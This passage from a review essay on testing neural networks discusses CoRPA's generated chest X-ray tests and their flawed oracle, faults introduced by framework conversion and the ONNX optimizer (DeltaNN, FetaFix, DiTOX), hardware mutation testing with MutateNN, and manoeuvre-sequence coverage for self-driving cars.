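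2. It makes four altered lists. In two of them it changes only the signs of the same disease, for example by replacing "fluid" with "meniscus sign", another indication of an effusion. In the other two it keeps the original signs and adds signs of a second, randomly chosen category, such as "infection" for pneumonia. The healthy and enlarged heart categories have only one concept each, so all four of their lists add a second category.
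3. It edits the report to match each list, deleting sentences and inserting ones from other reports.
4. It passes the edited report to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the team had fine-tuned on these X-rays, and the generator produces a new X-ray.

This generated 14,360 X-rays from 3,590 test X-rays. Rafferty and colleagues call them adversarial images, but each is an entirely new picture rather than a slightly altered original.

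The oracle depends on the kind of change. If CoRPA has changed only the signs of the same disease, the classifier should still predict that disease. If CoRPA has added a second category, the classifier should give its two highest scores to the original category and the new one. Rafferty and colleagues tested seven classifiers, chosen because the best entries in a recent chest X-ray competition used the same designs. The last column of the table gives the failure rate of a classifier that ranks the six categories at random, and is not from their paper.

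| Change to the report | Average failure rate | Range over seven classifiers | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the same disease | 47.3% | 38.5% to 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Second category added | 88.2% | 85.5% to 90.2% | 93.3% |
| All images | 80.1% | 76.1% to 82.2% | 91.4% |

The overall figure is high partly because four in five images are in the harder group. Six categories make 15 possible pairs, so a random ranking puts the right pair first one time in 15, and the classifiers did little better.

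Results were similar for AUROC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate one category from the others, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The seven classifiers averaged between 0.653 and 0.848 on the real X-rays and between 0.524 and 0.547 on the generated ones. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are vulnerable to clinically meaningful changes. But scores so close to guessing could also mean that the generated X-rays do not show the findings clearly, or that they differ from real ones in ways that confuse a classifier regardless of the findings. The team could have distinguished between these explanations by testing the classifiers on X-rays generated from the unedited reports, but the paper reports no such control.

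The failure rates also include mistakes that the classifiers might have made anyway. Rafferty and colleagues count any generated image that the classifier gets wrong as a success for CoRPA, without subtracting the classifier's usual errors. The classifiers were not strong, and on real X-rays of cancer the best of them reached an average precision of 0.177, where 1 is perfect.

For comparison, the team ran three general-purpose attacks that adjust pixels. Two classifiers, ResNeXt101 and DenseNet161, were among the three most robust to each of these attacks and among the three least robust to CoRPA. Rafferty and colleagues take this as evidence that general attacks miss clinical weaknesses. The reversal is suggestive, but the best and worst classifiers differ by only about six percentage points in overall failure rate under CoRPA, which is a small gap for ranking them.

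### Access, guidance and the right answer

| Method | Access to the network's internals | What determines the test inputs | How the tester knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tests | None | A model of human hearing and a choice of frames | The spoken words have not changed |
| Vision Checklist | None for the patch changes, gradients for the adversarial test | The tester's template | A hypothesis written beforehand |
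| CoRPA | None | Random changes to concepts, limited to combinations found in the dataset | The concepts in the edited report |

DeepXplore and DeepTest both read the outputs of individual neurons, so a tester cannot use them on a system that only returns answers. Wu and Rajan's method needs no such access, so they could test Google's commercial recogniser, and a hospital could in principle test a classifier it had bought.

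The drawback is that these methods mostly do not adapt to the network's responses. Unlike DeepTest, CoRPA makes four images per X-ray regardless of how the classifier responds to them. A tester learns how often a system fails under a given kind of change, but not how much remains untested, which neuron coverage was meant to measure.

### Whether the label still applies

All three methods face the same objection, which is that changing an input may also change the correct answer. The test would then count a classifier's correct new answer as an error.

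The speech tests have the best supporting evidence. Wu played 100 pairs of original and altered recordings to 20 people and asked which recording in each pair had been modified. On average they were right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If everyone judged every pair, guessing alone would rarely produce more than about 52%, so a score near 55% would mean that listeners noticed something in a few of the pairs. This matters little for the oracle, because it depends only on the words, and a recording can sound slightly odd without its words changing.

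Vision Checklist states the assumption explicitly, so others can challenge it, but Du and colleagues report no experiment on whether people still recognise the altered images. The problem is most serious when they cover the centre of an image. They treat the resulting fall in accuracy as a sign that the classifier was using the important region, so a failed test counts in the classifier's favour. In a medical image, the covered area may hide the tumour, so "no tumour" would be a reasonable answer. A tester would need to know where the tumour was before counting that answer as an error.

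CoRPA takes the new label from the edited report rather than assuming that the old one still applies. The new label is right only if the generated image shows what the report describes, and the paper reports no check of the images by a radiologist. The test also differs from what Rafferty and colleagues want, which is to imitate missed or mistaken diagnoses. A generator given a mistaken report should draw the mistaken finding as if it were real, so a classifier that detects the finding has read the image correctly.

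The oracle for healthy X-rays has a more basic fault, because it requires an answer that the team's own labelling rule excludes. When CoRPA adds signs of pneumonia to a healthy report, the classifier passes only if its top two answers are "pneumonia" and "healthy". But when Rafferty and colleagues labelled their data, they removed the healthy label from any report that mentioned a disease. The test set contains 1,620 healthy X-rays with four altered versions each, so the fault affects 6,480 of the 11,568 images in the group with a second category, or more than half. The 88.2% failure rate includes those images.

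## Faults in deployed networks and coverage of driving scenarios, 2022 to 2026

Engineers rarely run a trained network in its original form. They may convert it to another framework (a software library for building and running networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow), simplify its calculations to save time, and compile it for a particular graphics processor. None of these steps should change the network's outputs. Since 2022, Rajan and Nikolaos Louloudakis, a PhD student she supervised, have tested whether they do.

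They use differential testing, running ordinary images through the network before and after a change and comparing the outputs. DeepXplore also uses disagreements to find faults, but it compares separately trained networks, which can reasonably differ on a hard image. A disagreement between two versions of the same network is much harder to justify.

### Conversion between frameworks

After a 2022 workshop paper, *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis, Perry Gibson, José Cano and Rajan published a larger study, *DeltaNN* (2023). They varied the framework, the compiler's optimisation level and the hardware, and measured the share of images whose predicted label changed.

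The framework tests used three image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) and four frameworks: Keras, PyTorch, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, which is meant for phones and other small devices. Converting each classifier from each framework to the other three made 12 conversions per classifier and 36 in all. Eleven conversions crashed, ten changed no labels, and 15 ran normally but changed between 2.7% and 100% of the labels. Changing the compiler's optimisation level did not change any labels.

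An engineer notices a crash at once, but the 15 silent failures could go unnoticed until the network was in use. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *FetaFix*, went back to those 15 to find the causes and repair them. Their earlier tool, from *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), had dealt only with weights and biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. FetaFix works in four steps:

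1. It puts both versions into ONNX, a common file format for networks, so that it can compare them part by part.
2. It checks how each version receives its images, including the preprocessing, the image size and the order in which the numbers arrive.
3. It takes up to 100 images on which the versions agree and the same number on which they disagree. In each convolutional layer, it counts the individual outputs where the gap between the versions follows a different pattern in the two groups. The layers with the most such outputs become the main suspects.
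4. Starting with the most suspicious layer, it copies weights, settings or connections from the original into the converted version. It keeps a repair only if fewer labels then differ.

The table groups the 15 conversions by the repairs that worked.

| What FetaFix repaired | Conversions | Labels changed before | Labels changed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing alone | 5 | 36.0% to 83.4% | 0% |
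| Preprocessing and image size | 1 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Image size and order of the numbers, with other repairs | 3 | 32.4% to 47.2% | 0% |
| Weights and biases, in one case with preprocessing | 4 | 3.1% to 49.3% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Extra outputs and wrong padding | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Nothing | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The first row shows that the DeltaNN figures overstate how often converters damage a network. A network needs pixel values in the range it was trained on. If it was trained on values from −1 to 1 and the converted version receives values from 0 to 255, it will mislabel most images however good the conversion was. In those five cases, the team had used the preprocessing officially provided for the new framework, and the differences vanished when they used the original framework's preprocessing. The figures still show that an engineer can follow the official settings and deploy a network that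 gets most images wrong.

Other failures came from the converters. Some frameworks store a photograph with its three colour channels first and others store them last, so a converter has to reorder the numbers. In doing so it can swap height and width by mistake, which mirrors the picture along its diagonal. A 224 by 224 image has the same shape after the swap, so checking the shape doesn't reveal the error. FetaFix repaired three conversions with such input-ordering faults. In the conversion that changed every label, the converter had added extra outputs to the network and padded some layers incorrectly.

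FetaFix flagged 755 possible faults and repaired 462. Of these repairs, 430 replaced weights or biases in four conversions, all to TensorFlow Lite, and Louloudakis and colleagues say that many of the differences may share a cause, so 462 is not a count of separate bugs. The number of conversions repaired is a better measure. FetaFix fully repaired 12 of the 15 and improved two more, leaving 0.33% and 1.50% of labels different from the originals. On 10,000 images from another dataset, the 12 repaired networks matched the originals on every label.

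Most of the flagged items that FetaFix did not repair were harmless. For example, a converter might move padding from a layer's settings into a separate step without affecting the result. The split and inlined avionics programs in Rajan's MC/DC studies also had different structures but produced the same results.

Like neuron coverage, FetaFix uses activity inside the network, but it does so to locate a fault after a test has failed. Ranking the layers by this activity helped little. FetaFix repaired the networks about equally well without the ranking, which cut the number of repairs by at most 3.6%. This may be partly because FetaFix ranks layers by the number of outputs its statistical test flags, not the proportion, so large layers tend to rank higher. The test flags about one output in 20 by chance, so a layer with 100,000 outputs could have 5,000 flagged with nothing wrong.

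### The ONNX optimizer

Engineers can also simplify a network without leaving the ONNX format. The ONNX Optimizer offers 47 transformations, called passes, and by default applies those that merge operations or remove unnecessary ones. One pass merges a convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it. For a single input x, the two steps are

y = wx + b

z = γ(y − μ)/σ + β

Everything except x, y and z is fixed after training, so the pass can replace both steps with one:

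z = (γw/σ)x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β

With w = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 4, γ = 8 and β = 5, this equals 4x + 1.

In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the optimizer on 130 published networks. Their tool applies the default passes and compares the original and optimized versions on standard images or texts. If the optimizer crashes, produces an invalid network or changes the outputs, DiTOX tries each of the 47 passes separately to find the one responsible.

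They found 15 bugs, 14 of them new, affecting nine passes and the optimizer's general code. Twelve bugs caused crashes, two changed outputs, and one left unused data in the network. One of the two that changed outputs was in the merging pass, which in some networks wrote out the normalisation formula as several operations instead of folding it into the convolution. Several of these networks then gave different labels. The other output-changing bug silently upgraded older networks to a newer version of the format. The optimizer's developers acknowledged the reports.

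Under the default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an unusable network for 12 of the 130 networks (9.2%). It changed the outputs of 28 of 93 classifiers, 5 of 30 networks that locate objects in images, and 1 of 7 text networks.

The figure for classifiers depends on a strict comparison. DiTOX compares the ranked lists of each classifier's top one, five and ten labels using Kendall's tau. This is the number of label pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Louloudakis and Rajan count any value below 1 as a difference. Five labels make ten pairs, so swapping just the fourth and fifth gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which counts as a difference.

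No classifier's top prediction changed on any image. Of the 12 classifier designs listed as affected, eight had a different top ten on at most 0.05% of images, or about three in 5,500. Three others had a different top ten on between 0.25% and 1% of images. The largest change was in one version of ResNet50, where the top ten changed on 13% of images and the top five on 2%.

Louloudakis and Rajan treat these differences as faults because the optimizer is not supposed to alter numerical precision. But computers round after each operation, so even a correct merger can change the last digit of a score and swap two labels that were almost tied. Rounding could explain a change on one or two images, but it is a less convincing explanation for changes on 13% of them.

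For networks that draw boxes around objects, they divided the area shared by the old and new boxes by the total area the two cover. This averaged 84.8% on YOLOv3. Moving a square box sideways by a tenth of its width gives about 82%, so the shift was visible, though the network still recognised the same objects. A car that uses the box to judge its distance from a pedestrian could be affected even when the label is right.

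Some of these faults are so rare that finding them depends heavily on the number of test inputs. If a fault appears on one image in 5,500, a tester using 100 random images has less than a 2% chance of seeing it. DiTOX has no rule for deciding when the inputs are sufficient.

Running all 47 optimizer passes does not guarantee that each is meaningfully tested, because a pass may find nothing to change. Most passes left the text networks unchanged, which partly explains those networks' good results. A stricter coverage criterion would count a pass only when it altered a network, much as antecedent coverage counts a requirement only when its "if" part comes true. The order of the passes also matters, but Louloudakis and Rajan left it for future work because there are too many possible orders to try.

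### Planted faults on different hardware

Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) used mutation testing to see whether a fault has the same effect on different devices. They first released the work as a preprint named after their tool, MutateNN. The retitled version, *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, is listed by dblp among the workshop papers of ICST 2025, a software testing conference.

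MutateNN makes 21 changes, in six categories, to the code that runs a network. The team applied them to seven image classifiers and ran the altered versions on four devices, from a server to a small board called Hikey. Many of the changes had the same effect on all four devices. For example, altering layers, number types or inputs often ruined a classifier or crashed it.

Changes to conditions, however, produced results that varied between devices by up to 90.3%. In one mutant of the classifier AlexNet, MutateNN replaced "less than" with "less than or equal to". On one server, the mutant gave almost exactly the same answers as the original, but on Hikey the agreement fell to 77.5%.

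Louloudakis and colleagues attribute such differences to the design of the processors and their programming systems, but do not trace the exact cause. The changed condition may let a thread run past the end of its data. If eight values are numbered 0 to 7, changing "less than 8" to "less than or equal to 8" allows one more step, into memory whose contents may differ between devices. CLTestCheck planted similar mistakes in loops.

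They use the example to argue for testing on several devices with strict limits on acceptable differences. The same mutation in another classifier, ShuffleNet, gave 100% agreement on the server and 95.85% on Hikey. A tester who accepts differences of up to 5% would miss the ShuffleNet fault on both devices, so testing on more devices helps only if the limit is strict enough.

In this study, the team kept the images fixed and used the mutants to compare devices. They suggest that others use MutateNN to judge test suites. That would be one way to check whether suites with higher neuron coverage detect more deployment faults. The team applied each change everywhere it could occur in a network, so a single programming mistake would probably do less damage than these mutants do.

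### Sequences of driving manoeuvres

All these experiments test one input at a time, but a self-driving car can make a series of individually reasonable decisions and still end up in danger. Jin and Rajan (2026) propose coverage criteria for whole driving scenarios in *Maneuver Sequence Coverage of Scenarios for Autonomous Driving System*. They argue that failures often come from particular sequences of manoeuvres, and less often from single actions.

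Combinatorial coverage, in its usual form, requires every combination of a given number of manoeuvres to appear in some test, in any order. Sequential coverage also requires every order. With three manoeuvres and combinations of two, there are three unordered pairs and six ordered ones:

| Unordered pair | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| Brake and change lane | Brake, then change lane; change lane, then brake |
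| Brake and accelerate | Brake, then accelerate; accelerate, then brake |
| Change lane and accelerate | Change lane, then accelerate; accelerate, then change lane |

A scenario in which the car brakes, changes lane and then accelerates contains all three unordered pairs of these manoeuvres, so it achieves full combinatorial coverage by itself. If a pair still counts when another manoeuvre comes between its two members, the scenario covers three of the six ordered pairs, and a scenario with the reverse order covers the other three. The order can matter on the road because a car that brakes before changing lane enters the new lane slowly, in front of faster traffic, while a car that changes lane first brakes in front of whoever is now behind it.

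The lists grow quickly. For n manoeuvres taken t at a time without repeats, there are n!/(t!(n − t)!) combinations and n!/(n − t)! sequences. Ten manoeuvres taken four at a time give 210 combinations, each with 24 possible orders, for a total of 5,040 sequences. Allowing repeats raises the number of sequences to 10,000.

Jin and Rajan report that four-way sequential coverage detected 100% of violations and threats in a large set of scenarios, compared with 35% for four-way combinatorial coverage and about 30% for ComOpT, an existing measure. Their abstract does not name the dataset or the driving system, or define "detection rate".

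How impressive the result is depends on that definition. Suppose it means the share of known violations that remain when a tester keeps only enough scenarios to satisfy the criterion. Covering every order usually takes more scenarios than covering every combination, and a larger selection tends to include more violations. A criterion that required keeping the whole dataset would score 100% without being better at picking out dangerous scenarios.

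Suite size explained much of the gain from inlining in Rajan's earlier MC/DC experiments. Comparing the sequential suites with random suites of equal size, as Staats and colleagues did for requirements coverage, would show whether the order of manoeuvres matters or the sequential suites are simply bigger. The abstract doesn't give suite sizes.

### Different conditions, same sequence

Another objection to scenario coverage is that it assumes a driving system behaves consistently across situations. If a car brakes and changes lanes safely at 30 km/h on a dry, empty road, that sequence counts as covered, even though the car might fail to perform it safely at 90 km/h in heavy rain.

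Code coverage relies on a similar assumption, that one test that takes a branch represents every other input that would take it. A programmer can read a branch in ordinary code and judge whether that is reasonable, but nobody can do this for a network that interprets camera images. In the DeepTest experiments, fog alone caused steering errors, although the road and the correct manoeuvre stayed the same.

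The objection is about what Desmond Higham calls robustness, which includes adapting to "natural or unexpected changes" in a system's operating environment. He describes it this way in a blog post about *Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems*, the July 2026 theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A*, which he edited with Rajan. The issue covers autonomous driving among other applications. Higham wrote the post alone, and it does not discuss scenario coverage.

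Sequential coverage can still be useful if a system is inconsistent. If failures are more common in some sequences than in others, a tester who has to cover every sequence will reach the dangerous ones, and any gap in coverage will be a sequence nobody has tried. Covering a sequence does not establish that the system is safe on it. To support that claim, a tester would need to repeat each sequence at different speeds, in different weather and with different traffic, and report how often the system failed.

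Testing ten variations of each of the 5,040 sequences would take 50,400 runs. If a system failed in one of every 100 variations of a sequence, ten randomly chosen runs would miss the failure about 90% of the time.
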